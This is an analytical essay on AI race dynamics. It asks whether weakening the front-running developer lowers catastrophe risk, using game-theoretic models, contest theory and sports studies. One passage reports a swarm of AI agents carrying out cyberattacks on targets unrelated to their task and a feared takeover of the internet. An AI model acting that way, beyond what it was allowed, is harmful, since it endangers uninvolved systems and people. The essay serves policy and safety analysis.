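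In an example of Carlsmith's, the effect of stopping one country depends on why its rival is rushing. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50% if the one country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Stopping only the one country raises the risk to 60% if the rival was going to rush anyway. If the rival was rushing only because it feared losing, the risk may fall to 10%.

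A weakened leader can also make the eventual winner safer. In one of Grace's models, a developer divides its effort between speed and safety while its rival puts everything into speed. Unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom, and half of the developer's safety work carries over to the rival. The developer does best by putting everything into safety, even though this cuts its chance of winning from 50% to zero. So the world may lose less than it seems to when a careful leader falls behind. But this requires the leader to keep doing safety research and the rival to use it, which may not happen if the leader is fighting to regain first place.

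### Why a desperate runner-up can be the greater danger

The runner-up might cause a disaster while it is still behind, by gambling on a system that it doesn't understand. The analysis so far has left out this risk by assuming that the runner-up poses no danger until it takes the lead. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models the risk for two states racing to use a dangerous technology.

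Each state can use the technology now or wait until it knows how to use it more safely. More powerful versions improve its chance of winning but raise the risk of a disaster that would hurt both states. As a state learns more, it can get the same performance with less risk. A state that is behind must therefore choose between probably losing and using a version it barely understands.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows when a runner-up would gamble. The runner-up counts a disaster as a loss of 1 and a rival's safe victory as a loss of *e*, its enmity toward that rival. The leader will win safely if nobody interferes. If a capable runner-up gambles, it has a 40% chance of winning, a 20% chance of causing a disaster, and a 40% chance of failing, in which case the leader wins safely. Its expected loss is 0.2 + 0.4*e* if it gambles and *e* if it waits, so it gambles if *e* is above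 one third.

A weaker runner-up has only a 5% chance of winning and the same 20% chance of disaster, so it gambles only if its enmity is above 0.8.

Now suppose the runner-up catches up. Both states can then use a version they understand better. Each attempt has a 40% chance of winning and a 2% chance of disaster. If they keep trying until one of them wins or disaster occurs, the total chance of disaster is about 5%.

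| Runner-up | Enmity | Chance of disaster while it is behind | Chance of disaster if it catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| capable | 0.7 | 20% | 5% |
| capable | 0.2 | 0% | 5% |
| weak | 0.7 | 0% | 5% |

Stafford and colleagues find that when enmity is high and the runner-up is fairly capable, the shared risk falls if the runner-up catches up. When enmity is only moderate or the runner-up is weak, the runner-up holds back while it is behind, and catching up makes the race more dangerous.

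Under Armstrong and colleagues' rule, safety equals the lead divided by enmity, so a tie is the most dangerous position. The two models give different results because catching up teaches a team nothing about safety in Armstrong's, while in Stafford's the knowledge that makes a state more capable also lets it reduce the risk. AI probably falls between the two, since developers learn about their systems by building them but can also make them much more capable without understanding them any better.

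This is not a general argument for weakening the leader. The runner-up becomes safer by learning more, and slowing the leader only gives the runner-up more time to learn before the leader wins. If outsiders instead reduced the leader's knowledge, for example by driving away its best researchers, they could produce a tie between two developers who both understand too little. The risk also falls if the leader gets so far ahead that the runner-up gives up.

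The model fits rival states better than Anthropic and OpenAI. Many people at either company would presumably much prefer the other's safe success to a catastrophe, which suggests that enmity between the companies is moderate. Government officials may feel differently. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that they could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment gives only weak evidence that individuals take more risks when they are behind.

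Two other results suggest limits to what moving the runner-up closer can achieve. Stafford and colleagues find that when neither side is using the riskiest technology, making it safer can backfire by persuading them to start. Sharing safety methods with a runner-up could have this effect. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that races are usually more dangerous when a small advantage has a large effect on who wins. Weakening the leader changes who has the advantage, but not how much an advantage affects the outcome.

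### When fewer resources mean less safety

Weakening a company usually means taking away resources such as money, chips or staff. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines how firms divide such resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Safety work delays AGI but lowers the conditional doom risk, the chance of catastrophe if somebody reaches AGI.

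When the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm faces more rivals and puts a larger share of its resources into speed. AGI arrives sooner, and the risk of doom once it arrives is higher.

The number of firms also determines whether they should want AGI at all. In an invented case, a safe win is worth 10 to the winner, every firm loses 10 if doom occurs, and the chance of doom is 20%. The winner can expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10, or 6, while every other firm can expect −2. The average expected payoff per firm is about 0.7 with three firms, zero with four and −0.4 with five. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues use the term "critical market size" for the number of firms at which the expected payoff turns negative.

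Firms keep racing above that number because leaving wouldn't protect them. In the example, a firm that drops out can still expect to lose 2 when somebody else builds AGI, so it prefers to stay and hope to win. In a UChicago Harris (2026) article on the research, Dziuda explains that firms "may as well participate". *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar "suicide region", in which competition pushes firms to invest as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by doing so.

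Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but raises conditional doom risk on one side of the critical size and lowers it on the other. Cutting every firm's resources would therefore delay AGI and have the opposite effect on that risk.

| Effect of cutting every firm's resources | Below the critical size | Above the critical size |
|---|---|---|
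| Expected arrival of AGI | later | later |
| Conditional doom risk | higher | lower |

A simplified model of the race, in which the danger depends on how firms divide their resources, gives one explanation. How much firms hurry depends on their wish to beat each other and on what they expect AGI to bring. Below the critical size, AGI is good for the average firm, so firms also hurry to get it sooner. With more resources, AGI is already close and there is less to gain from bringing it closer, so firms can put a larger share into safety. Above the critical size, AGI is bad for the average firm, so they all have a reason to delay it. More resources weaken that reason, because AGI will arrive soon whatever any one firm does, and the wish to beat rivals becomes the stronger motive.

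Whether cutting the leader's resources makes the remaining companies safer depends on which side of the critical size the industry is on. In the invented case, the critical size is nine firms if the chance of doom is 10%, four if it is 20%, and one if it is 50%. There are perhaps three companies at the frontier, so people who disagree about the danger will also disagree about whether a cut would have this effect.

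The result also doesn't cover the case where only one firm loses resources. If the leader's chips and staff disappear, AGI probably arrives later, but below the critical size a leader with fewer resources may spend less on safety. If those resources go to its rivals, the industry's total stays the same. If the company that disappears were as cautious as those that remain, one could infer that destroying it would be safer than weakening it, because fewer competitors would then hold the same resources.

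Companies also have reasons to race that weakening the leader can't remove. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the reasons for racing into impatience, disregard for harm to others, and the contest for first place. Weakening the leader changes the contest, but it doesn't make the other firms more patient or more concerned about everyone else. By contrast, UChicago Harris reports that if one company convincingly commits to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too. An outside restriction might be equally convincing, but it wouldn't ensure that the leader spent more on safety.

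### A lead large enough to take power

A developer far ahead of everyone else could be dangerous even if its AI does exactly what its owner wants. The owner might use it to dominate markets, manipulate elections or defeat armies. Someone who fears this has a reason to weaken even a very careful leader.

Leads of a few weeks or months are probably too short for that, but they may not stay short. Suppose a company is three months ahead, and its AI then doubles the company's pace of research for six months. In that time it makes as much progress as the runner-up would in 12 months, so its lead grows to nine months. By the time a lead is obviously dangerous, the leader may be too powerful for anyone to weaken.

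*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing isn't in anyone's interest, including the likely winner's, and that countries can use deterrence and cooperation to influence whether their opponents race. Carlsmith discusses one form of deterrence that would weaken the leader by force, in which countries sabotage each other's most advanced AI projects. He thinks it would be dangerously unstable, partly because it works only while countries can't defend their projects.

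Carlsmith's larger concern is that restraint can concentrate power. To stop everyone from building dangerous AI, governments might merge their projects into one, or let a single country gain enough military power to enforce the rules. Whoever controlled that project or that military could then abuse it. He also acknowledges that unrestrained development can concentrate power, and that a slowdown could give societies time to build better checks on it.

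This concern applies less to slowing one company. As Carlsmith points out, America's aviation regulator can certify planes without building any. A regulator that delays Anthropic's next model likewise gains no AI of its own, whereas a government that took over the company's models would gain a great deal. But if the delay puts OpenAI ahead by as much as Anthropic was before, power is just as concentrated. Outsiders who want to prevent a seizure of power therefore have to narrow the gap without reversing it.

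Carlsmith also worries that democratic countries will slow down and lose ground to authoritarian ones. He thinks people concerned about AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this downside. When only one company is slowed, the loss is easy to overstate, because another American company would take over before a Chinese one. Suppose a Chinese developer working independently would reach the dangerous capability at month 19, seven months after the American leader. If outsiders delay that leader by five months, the American runner-up still gets there at month 15. The world gains three months, but the American lead over China shrinks by the same amount, from seven months to four. If the Chinese developer depends on American methods, it slows down too, and the lead shrinks by less.

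## What do rivals do when the front-runner is slowed?

So far the runner-up has either kept to its own schedule or slowed down because it had less to copy. It may also change how hard it tries, speeding up because it can now win or slowing down because a weaker leader puts less pressure on it.

How rivals respond can determine whether the world gains any time. In the earlier example, delaying the leader by five months gained only three, because the runner-up still arrived at month 15. If the runner-up responds by working a quarter faster, it arrives at month 12, when the leader would have without the delay, and the world gains no time. If it works a fifth slower, it needs almost 19 months, so the leader still arrives first, at month 17, and the world gains the full five months.

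### Why a weaker favourite can mean a harder race

Economists use models of contests to study these responses. One of the simplest is the all-pay auction, in which all contestants pay their bids, which represent effort, but only the highest bidder wins. *The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) lists research races, lobbying and political campaigns among the model's uses. It also explains that a contestant's value for the prize can represent its ability, since a contestant that gets more done with the same resources can make more effort.

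Suppose the two strongest contestants value the prize at *v*1 and *v*2, with *v*1 at least as large as *v*2, and nobody else finds it worth competing. Expected total effort is then

(*v*2 / 2)(1 + *v*2 / *v*1).

The runner-up never puts in more effort than *v*2, so the leader never needs to either, and the leader's effort averages *v*2 / 2. The runner-up's average is lower because it makes no effort with probability (*v*1 − *v*2) / *v*1.

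With values of 10, 4 and 3.6, the runner-up gives up 60% of the time, the third contestant never competes, and total effort averages 2.8. The table shows what happens as outsiders weaken the leader, and its last column gives the average effort of whoever tries hardest.

| Leader's value | Leader's effort | Runner-up's effort | Third contestant's effort | Total | Highest effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
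| 10 | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 2.8 | 2.27 |
| 6 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 | 3.33 | 2.44 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2.67 |
| excluded | none | 1.8 | 1.62 | 3.42 | 2.34 |

Cutting the leader's value from 10 to 4 leaves its own effort unchanged but more than doubles the runner-up's. Excluding the leader also raises total effort, because the two remaining contestants are evenly matched. *Rigging the lobbying process* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1993) applied this result, known as the exclusion principle, to politics. A politician who wants to collect as much as possible from lobbyists may do best to shut out the one who wants the favour most.

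This is a warning to anyone who wants less racing, but total effort may be the wrong measure. If the danger comes mainly from the most advanced system, the highest individual effort matters more. Excluding the leader raises total effort by 22% but the highest individual effort by only 3%. Pulling the leader back to the runner-up's level is worse on both measures, and it was also worse for safety in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

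The kind of setback also matters. Gale and Stegeman (1994), in *Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions*, point out that the exclusion principle depends on the greatest effort always winning. They consider a rule under which the strongest contestant wins only if it beats the others by a set margin. As long as the margin is smaller than the gap between the top two values, the strongest contestant adds the whole margin to its effort and the others don't change theirs. With values of 10 and 4 and a margin of 3, the leader's average effort rises from 2 to 5, while the runner-up's stays at 0.8.

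A one-off loss of progress, such as a ruined training run, resembles this margin. By the same reasoning, the leader would make up the entire setback and outsiders would gain no time. A lasting loss of chips or staff is more like a cut in the leader's value, and such a cut encourages the runner-up.

These results apply to a race in which two contestants stand out. When one strong contestant faces several equally matched followers, Baye and colleagues find that many outcomes are possible. Total effort is highest if only one follower competes and lowest if all the followers behave alike. If OpenAI and Google were about equally far behind Anthropic, their response might depend partly on whether each expected the other to try for first place.

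### How people respond to a favourite

The best-known evidence that a favourite discourages its rivals comes from golf. *Quitters Never Win* (Brown, 2011) found that professional golfers took about 0.2 more strokes in the first round, and 0.8 more over the whole tournament, when Tiger Woods played than when he didn't. Brown told Kellogg Insight, a publication of Northwestern University's business school, that the effect disappeared when Woods was in a slump. His slump is the closest parallel here to slowing a leader, and it suggests that rivals would try harder.

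Later researchers have cast doubt on the result. Connolly and Rendleman, in *The (Adverse) Incentive Effects of Competing with Superstars* (2014), argue that Brown's research design was flawed and that correcting it leaves no evidence of an effect. Babington, Goerg and Kitchens, in *Do Tournaments with Superstars Encourage or Discourage Competition?* (2017), estimated a first-round effect of 0.87 strokes for highly ranked golfers, close to Brown's 0.60. But their estimate for the whole tournament, 1.2 strokes, was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Their results also depended on which tournaments they included and whether they adjusted for conditions that affect every player's score on the same day. They found no reliable effect on the top competitors of golfer Annika Sörenstam or skiers Hermann Maier and Lindsey Vonn.

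One possible explanation is that the size of the gap matters. *The Queen's Gambit* (Bilen and Matros, 2021) studied 2.1 million moves from elite chess tournaments. Players made more mistakes than expected when they faced a star. In games against each other, though, the top players made fewer mistakes if the star in their tournament was only slightly better, and more if the star was far better.

Bilen and Matros explain this with a contest in which the better player is more likely to win but not certain to. In an example with a prize worth 10 to the underdog and 4 to the star, the underdog's effort is 1.6 if the star is ten times as able, 2.5 if the star is two and a half times as able, and about 2.0 if they are equally able. Weakening a dominant star therefore makes the underdog try harder at first, but weakening the star too much makes both players reduce their effort. If they valued the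 prize equally, effort would peak when they were equally able.

Darts offers a cleaner test, because one player's throws don't interfere with the other's. *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* (Brox and Goller, 2024) analysed 4,776 professional matches and found that the weaker player did worse as the skill gap grew. A head start improved the weaker player's performance without harming the stronger player's, and it helped most when the gap was large. But the stronger player also did slightly better when the gap was larger, which standard contest theory doesn't predict. Brox and Goller suggest that strong players may play worse under the pressure of a close match.

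Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, in *Competition and Innovation* (2005), compared British companies' patents with the level of competition in their industries. Innovation rose with competition up to a point, then fell. They argue that firms level with their rivals innovate to get ahead, while firms far behind see too little reward in catching up. So slowing the leader could make a distant follower innovate more if it turned that follower into a close rival. But the study didn't test what happens when a leader suffers a setback.

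We can't tell from this how large the response would be in AI. A golfer takes roughly 280 strokes over four rounds, so even Brown's original estimate is a change of about 0.3%. Professional athletes are probably already trying about as hard as they can, whereas a company can raise more money or move chips between uses. Unlike athletes, AI companies may also have reason to fear that winning too quickly will kill everyone.

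### Rivals that fear the same catastrophe

The economist Li Gan includes that fear in a model of an AI race in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Three equal developers each choose how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable, devote another 5% to safety research, and use the rest to serve customers. The race starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

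The developers hurry for two reasons. First, a developer that arrives earlier is more likely to win the commercial prize. A year's head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5, so a developer a year ahead of both rivals wins 55% of the time. Second, a catastrophe at any one company ruins all three, so a developer that speeds up bears only a third of the loss it risks for the industry.

Gan combines these forces in a hurdle, the fall in total hazard that a developer requires before it accepts another month of delay:

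*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Here *N* is the number of developers, *r* is the rate at which they discount the future, κ is how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of what the industry stands to gain. With *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25% a month, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, the hurdle is about 8.3%, of which the prize accounts for 7.5 percentage points. If the developers chose one pace together, the hurdle would be 0.25%, because one of them would win the prize at any speed and they would take the whole hazard into account.

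In Gan's model, developers that race use 50% of their computing power for research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all follow the rule that is best for them as a group, they use 0.06%, take 69 months and face a 6% chance. Gan then slows one developer and lets the other two respond.

| One developer's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three do the same |
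|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

The rivals slow down, but this gains little time because research has diminishing returns in the model and computing power keeps growing. By Gan's formula, cutting their research share from 50% to 35% delays the rivals only from month 18 to about month 20.

Most of the reduction in risk comes from the developer that nearly stopped, which no longer contributes its third of the danger. If its rivals had stayed at 50%, the risk would still have fallen to about 61%. But in Fudenberg and Koh's models, the danger comes only from the most advanced developer. Under that assumption, the same response from its rivals would reduce the risk only to about 71%.

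When one of three developers nearly stops, each of the other two has about a half chance of winning the prize, up from a third. Each then has a reason to slow down, because it has more to lose in a catastrophe, and a reason to hurry, because it is in a close contest with the other. In Gan's main case these reasons nearly cancel out, and the private gain from arriving a month earlier falls by less than a tenth.

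Whether rivals speed up or slow down depends on how the prize compares with what a surviving developer would be worth without it. Gan finds that when one of three equal developers slows a little, the others slow down if the prize is more than three times that value and speed up if it is less. In the main case the prize is exactly three times that value, so the others don't respond to a small slowdown. If one developer drops out completely, the same formula implies that the others slow down if the prize is more than that value and speed up if it is less. With a prize between one and three times that value, rivals would therefore speed up slightly in response to a small slowdown but slow down if the developer stopped.

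### What if the slowed developer was ahead?

The developers in Gan's model start out equal, so there is no leader for outsiders to weaken. But the formula for a developer's gain from speed works for any chance of winning, so we can use it to estimate how followers would respond to a slowed leader. Suppose a leader is about 15 months ahead of two equal followers, which gives it a 60% chance of winning the prize.

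| Leader's position | Each follower's chance of the prize | Follower's gain from arriving a month earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 15 months ahead | 20% | 2.5% |
| level with the followers | 33% | 2.75% |
| out of the race | 50% | 2.5% |

Followers have the strongest reason to hurry when outsiders slow the leader until it is level with them, as in the all-pay auction. If the leader drops out, they have only as much reason to hurry as they did at the start. When the leader is only three months ahead, a follower's gain from hurrying is already within 1% of its peak. If these numbers were right, slowing a leader as close as today's would hardly change its rivals' speed.

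These figures may well be wrong. The 75% chance of catastrophe comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan calls the figures illustrative. Gan also cites surveys of AI researchers in which typical estimates are 5 to 10%. If the starting chance is 25% instead, the hurdle falls from 8.3% to 1.7% and the common rule reduces the risk to about 4%. Gan set the strength of the contest by assuming that developers choose to spend half their computing power on research, but the model can't reproduce that choice when the starting chance is below about 12%.

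The developers in the model also choose one research share for the whole race and never observe who is ahead. A real runner-up could wait until the leader slows and then move its chips to research. Gan studies a developer that commits to slowing down, but one weakened by outsiders might put a larger share of its remaining resources into catching up.

Losing a competitor altogether could calm the others more than this suggests. In Gan's two-developer case, they spend 11% on research and the risk is 53%. But that case assumes each developer now causes half of the industry's danger, so each bears more of the risk it creates. If each system is as dangerous as before, the same equations leave the two at about 35%.

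Making every developer's practices safer doesn't stop the race either. When Gan raises every developer's safety share from 5% to 25%, the developers increase their research share from 50% to 75%, and the risk falls only to 54%. The White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 requires safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so Gan doesn't expect it to slow the race. In the model, developers do slow to the common pace if they all publish their findings immediately, because nobody can get ahead. In practice they would publish late and keep some results private, and foreign rivals would learn from whatever they released.

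### What rivals know, and what they do about safety

Rivals can respond to a slowdown only if they learn about it. A lawsuit against Anthropic would be public, but a failed training run might stay secret for months.

Emery-Xu and colleagues study how states in a race behave when they know each other's positions. States that learn they are far apart compete less, but those that learn they are close drastically reduce safety to win. On balance, the researchers find that the race is safer when positions are public than when each state knows only its own, except in highly decisive races, where even a small advantage almost settles who wins.

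This suggests that publicly weakening a leader is most dangerous when it leaves the runner-up close behind, because the runner-up would learn that a few shortcuts might be enough to win. If the leader was still far ahead, the same publicity could discourage the runner-up from trying. Anthropic's lead is now small enough that OpenAI would take almost any public setback to Anthropic as a sign that first place is within reach, though OpenAI probably thinks so already.

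It isn't clear how much a lead in the AI race matters to the final outcome. Recent public leads have lasted only a few months and haven't forced any competitor out, so a small lead doesn't seem decisive today. That could change if AI systems take over most AI research, because a small lead might then grow quickly. The same setback to the front-runner would then be riskier.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) examines how the price of computing power affects developers' safety choices. Each developer divides what it buys between performance and safety, and greater performance can make a system harder to keep safe. If that effect is strong, helping the weaker developer catch up leads both to cut corners on safety, but if it is weak, the two can be closely matched and still stay safe. The paper considers subsidies rather than penalties, but making chips more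 expensive for the leader would also narrow the gap.

They find that raising the price of computing power for every developer has a different effect. If safety and performance both grow with the square root of the computing power spent on them, a higher price improves safety only if doubling performance more than halves the safety achieved by the same safety spending. In that case, developers cut performance enough to make up for spending less on safety. So higher chip prices could be useful if they affected every developer, and harmful if they affected only the leader.

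### Which facts would settle the disagreement?

The models' predictions differ partly because of their assumptions about what second place is worth. In the all-pay auction it is worth nothing, so a runner-up with a new chance of winning has a strong reason to try harder. In Gan's model a losing developer keeps a valuable business as long as there is no catastrophe. The AI market currently looks more like the one in Gan's model, with several companies selling competing AI products. Sales data could show how much business a company loses by releasing an AI model a few months late. If the loss is small, rivals have less to gain from rushing when the leader slows.

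Rivals' responses also depend on how much they fear catastrophe. Contestants in an all-pay auction have no such fear, and the developers in Gan's model slow down only because they expect to lose their own companies. If a runner-up's executives think the chance of catastrophe is 1%, they will behave more like the auction's contestants. Their past willingness to make sacrifices is better evidence of their beliefs than their public statements.

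Rivals may also be unable to speed up. In most of these models a contestant can choose any level of effort, but a company needs chips, electricity and engineers, and a data centre can take years to build. During a two-month delay, a rival could do little more than move chips from customers to research. If the leader's customers switched to the rival at the same time, it would need more of its chips to serve them. OpenAI was short of computing power in September, so taking Anthropic's customers might slow OpenAI's research for a few months, then speed it up once the extra revenue had paid for more chips.

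The delay's absolute length therefore matters, as well as its length relative to the lead. A longer delay gives rivals more time to raise money and expand, and the leader's troubles may help them persuade investors.

Anthropic's current delay is a chance to see how rivals respond. OpenAI and Google have known since the end of November that Anthropic won't begin pretraining its next model before January. If either moves chips from serving customers to research or brings forward a training run, that would support the view that rivals speed up when they see an opening. If they extend their own safety checks, that would suggest they had been hurrying partly because Anthropic was. Their release dates will be weak evidence, since they probably planned this winter's models months ago. Records of how they divided their computing power before and after the announcement would be much better.

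## What happens when some developers are more careful than others?

In most of these models, all developers fear catastrophe equally. Real developers probably don't, and people who oppose weakening the leader often think it is the most careful. But competition might make it less careful. A rival might also take the risks the leader avoids, in which case the leader's caution protects nobody.

### Why a careful developer loosens its limits

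*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models developers who each decide how freely their AI may act. A freer system does better against its competitors, but past some unknown level of freedom it causes a catastrophe that destroys everyone. The risk therefore depends only on the developer that gives its AI the most freedom.

With two developers, one that allows freedom *x* against a rival that allows *y* has the expected payoff

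(1 − *F*) × [*x*ᵅ / (*x*ᵅ + *y*ᵅ)] × π − *F*.

*F* is the chance of catastrophe, which rises with the larger of *x* and *y*. The fraction in square brackets is the developer's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, and α measures how much a small advantage helps. The value of winning is π, on a scale where surviving without winning is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −1. A careful developer has a low π. A developer with a π of 0.1 would accept one more percentage point of catastrophe risk only if its chance of winning rose by at least ten percentage points.

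Suppose α is 3 and the rival's system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. A developer that allows its own system half as much freedom has a one in nine chance of winning, if everyone survives. Matching the rival would raise that to one in two and leave the chance of catastrophe at 10%, so any developer that values winning at all would loosen its limits. The same reasoning applies whenever one developer is more restrained than another, so in equilibrium they all allow the same amount of freedom.

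When all developers have the same level of freedom, loosening further adds risk, so a developer does it only if it values winning enough. If the developer with the highest π has no reason to loosen, neither do the others. Suppose the risk rises in proportion to freedom and α is still 3. Two developers with a π of 0.01 can hold the risk at 0.7%. If one of them has a π of 0.1 instead, the lowest risk they can sustain is 6.7%, so the more careful developer accepts nine times the risk even though its values haven't changed.

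Worse outcomes can last too, including no restraint at all, because no developer can lower the risk by holding back alone. Polborn notes that only the safest of these outcomes survives if the developers choose in turn. A leader that visibly committed to limits first might therefore prevent an unnecessarily risky outcome, but it couldn't hold the risk below the level set by the most reckless developer. If even a small advantage is nearly certain to decide the contest, all the developers drop every limit, however little they value winning.

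Loosening the limits requires no spending in this model. If more powerful AI did require expensive investment, Polborn expects that a developer that cares much less about winning would build a less powerful system than the others. That developer would then remain cautious despite competition, but the rival's system would still determine the risk.

### Why two competitors are the worst number

Adding competitors makes this race safer. The table gives the lowest risk that can last when every developer has a π of 0.1.

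| Developers | Risk if α = 3 | Risk if α = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 40% |
| 5 | 4.7% | 38% |
| 10 | 3.4% | 34% |

These figures allow for loosening by any amount. Polborn uses a shorter formula that considers only small steps. It gives 2.6% and 21% for ten developers, and two is still the worst number. At the levels it gives for ten, a developer could gain by taking a large step, so those levels wouldn't last.

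With more rivals, a slightly freer system is less likely to make the difference between losing and winning. The harm a developer risks to itself hardly shrinks, because a catastrophe kills it no matter how many others die. With pollution, by contrast, each polluter bears a smaller share of the damage as the number of polluters grows. The harm to the developer does shrink slightly, because survival is worth less to a developer that is less likely to win. Polborn keeps this effect small by assuming that π is at most 1, which means no developer would prefer a coin toss between victory and catastrophe to surviving without the prize.

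Other models reach the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. Extra competitors usually shrink the lead in Armstrong and colleagues' model, and they push firms to favour speed over safety in Polborn's later paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda. Polborn's earlier result also assumes that newcomers are no more reckless than the developers already racing. If a third developer with a π of 0.2 joins two with a π of 0.1, the lowest lasting risk rises from 6.7% to 11%. A new competitor is therefore reassuring only if outsiders know something about how cautious it is.

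### When the leader's identity counts

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the first success ends the race, so only the winner's precautions matter. Polborn assumes that every developer has a competing product and that any of these products could cause the catastrophe. Replacing a careful winner with a reckless one is therefore disastrous in Armstrong and colleagues' model, whereas in Polborn's the reckless developer's system was already a danger while it was behind.

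Today's accidents look more like the second case. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of OpenAI's agents that carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task. Amodei fears that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. A company wouldn't have to be in the lead to cause this. But the first case would fit better if one developer built AI powerful enough to stop all the others, because only its precautions would then matter.

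### What happens when developers copy success

Unlike Polborn's developers, who work out their best choice, those in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) copy whoever is doing well. They race in pairs for a large prize. Some always take precautions, some never do, and others start safely and then repeat their opponent's last move. Skipping precautions multiplies a developer's speed by *s*, but a developer that always skips them loses everything with probability *p*.

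If the prize is close, it matters much more than any profits along the way. Two safe developers share it. Two unsafe ones also share it, but they finish *s* times sooner and lose their winnings with probability *p*, so the pair does better by being safe if *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. But an unsafe developer that meets a safe one wins the whole prize, which helps unsafe behaviour spread. Safe behaviour is more likely to spread than unsafe behaviour only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*).

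When skipping precautions makes a developer one and a half times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between the two thresholds, the developers would be better off if all were safe, but the unsafe ones take over. Developers who start out safe and then copy their opponent don't prevent this, because in a short race the opponent keeps the head start it gained in the first round. If the prize is far away, regular profits count for more and safe developers usually do better. Caution is therefore hardest to maintain when developers think the race is nearly over.

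Han and colleagues find that when there are more competitors, unsafe development prevails under a wider range of conditions, even though it is against the common interest. A larger group is more likely to include at least one developer that never takes precautions, and that developer wins. Polborn's result differs because he holds the most reckless developer's values fixed as the number of developers grows.

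Some developers also have more influence than others. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models networks where a few developers compete with many others and most compete with only a few. Unsafe development is much less common in these networks than in ones where every developer has the same number of competitors.

A likely reason is that a well-connected developer ends up competing against rivals that have copied it. Suppose *s* is 1.5 and *p* is 50%, and count the whole prize, spread over the length of a safe developer's race, as 1. A well-connected unsafe developer earns 0.75 against each safe rival, but only 0.375 once that rival has copied it. A well-connected safe developer earns 0.5 against each rival that has copied it.

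The researchers then made the best-connected developers permanently safe. In short races, a small minority of these developers was enough to move many others towards safety. In long races with a thousand developers, making only the most connected one permanently safe was usually enough to convert everyone. When there were too few permanently safe developers, giving them extra money or speed didn't have the same effect. This counts against protecting a careful leader's lead simply on the assumption that being faster gives it more influence.

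The benefit almost disappears when Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each developer's earnings by its number of connections. Well-connected developers are influential in the model partly because they earn more in total, which makes others more likely to copy them. A careful AI company might likewise lose its influence if it stopped making money. But a network of a thousand developers is a poor model of the three or so companies at the frontier, which can also study each other's reasons as well as profits.

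### The Saviour's Trap

A developer may also be wrong to think it is the careful one. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls this the "Saviour's Trap". In its model, two developers race to deploy AGI, and the first to deploy takes everything. Deployment costs *I*, and a safe AGI is worth *V*. A catastrophe costs each developer *D*, whoever causes it. Each developer thinks its own AGI would be safe with probability *q* and its rival's with probability *r*.

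Deploying first is worth *qV* − (1 − *q*)*D* − *I*. Letting the rival go first is worth −(1 − *r*)*D*. The advantage of going first is the difference between them:

*qV* − *I* + *D*(*q* − *r*).

If the developer thinks it and the other developer are equally safe, *D* drops out, so even an enormous catastrophe gives it no reason to wait. If it thinks it is safer, the last term, which the paper calls the "saviour premium", is positive.

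Suppose *I* is 10, *D* is 100 and *q* is 80%. A developer that considers its rival just as safe deploys if AGI is worth more than 12.5. If it puts the rival's chance at 75%, it deploys if AGI is worth more than 6.25. Between either threshold and 37.5, it expects to lose by deploying, but to lose more by letting its rival go first. If *D* is 200, the same five-point difference makes it willing to deploy AGI that is worth nothing to stop the rival from deploying. So the developer that most fears catastrophe can have the strongest motive to hurry. Both developers may believe that their rival is less safe, though at most one can be right.

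*D* drops out only because the model assumes that the rival will deploy if this developer doesn't. If the rival would wait too, fear of catastrophe gives both a reason to hold off. Waiting also makes deployment safer, since the paper assumes that the chance of a safe deployment grows with research time *t* as 1 − e^(−λ*t*). If λ is 0.1 a month, that chance is 59% after nine months and 70% after 12. Suppose the rival's chance is always five percentage points lower, but it was going to wait until month 12. A developer that rushes to deploy at month nine then lowers the chance of a safe deployment from 65% to 59%, even though it is right about being the more careful of the two.

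### Did a belief in its own caution speed up Anthropic?

Shaya Zarkesh, who joined Anthropic in October 2024 and came to lead a research infrastructure team, thinks something similar happened there. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, published about three months after leaving the company, Zarkesh (2026) argues that people who think Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and that this makes it easier for them to compromise on safety when caution might make the company fall behind.

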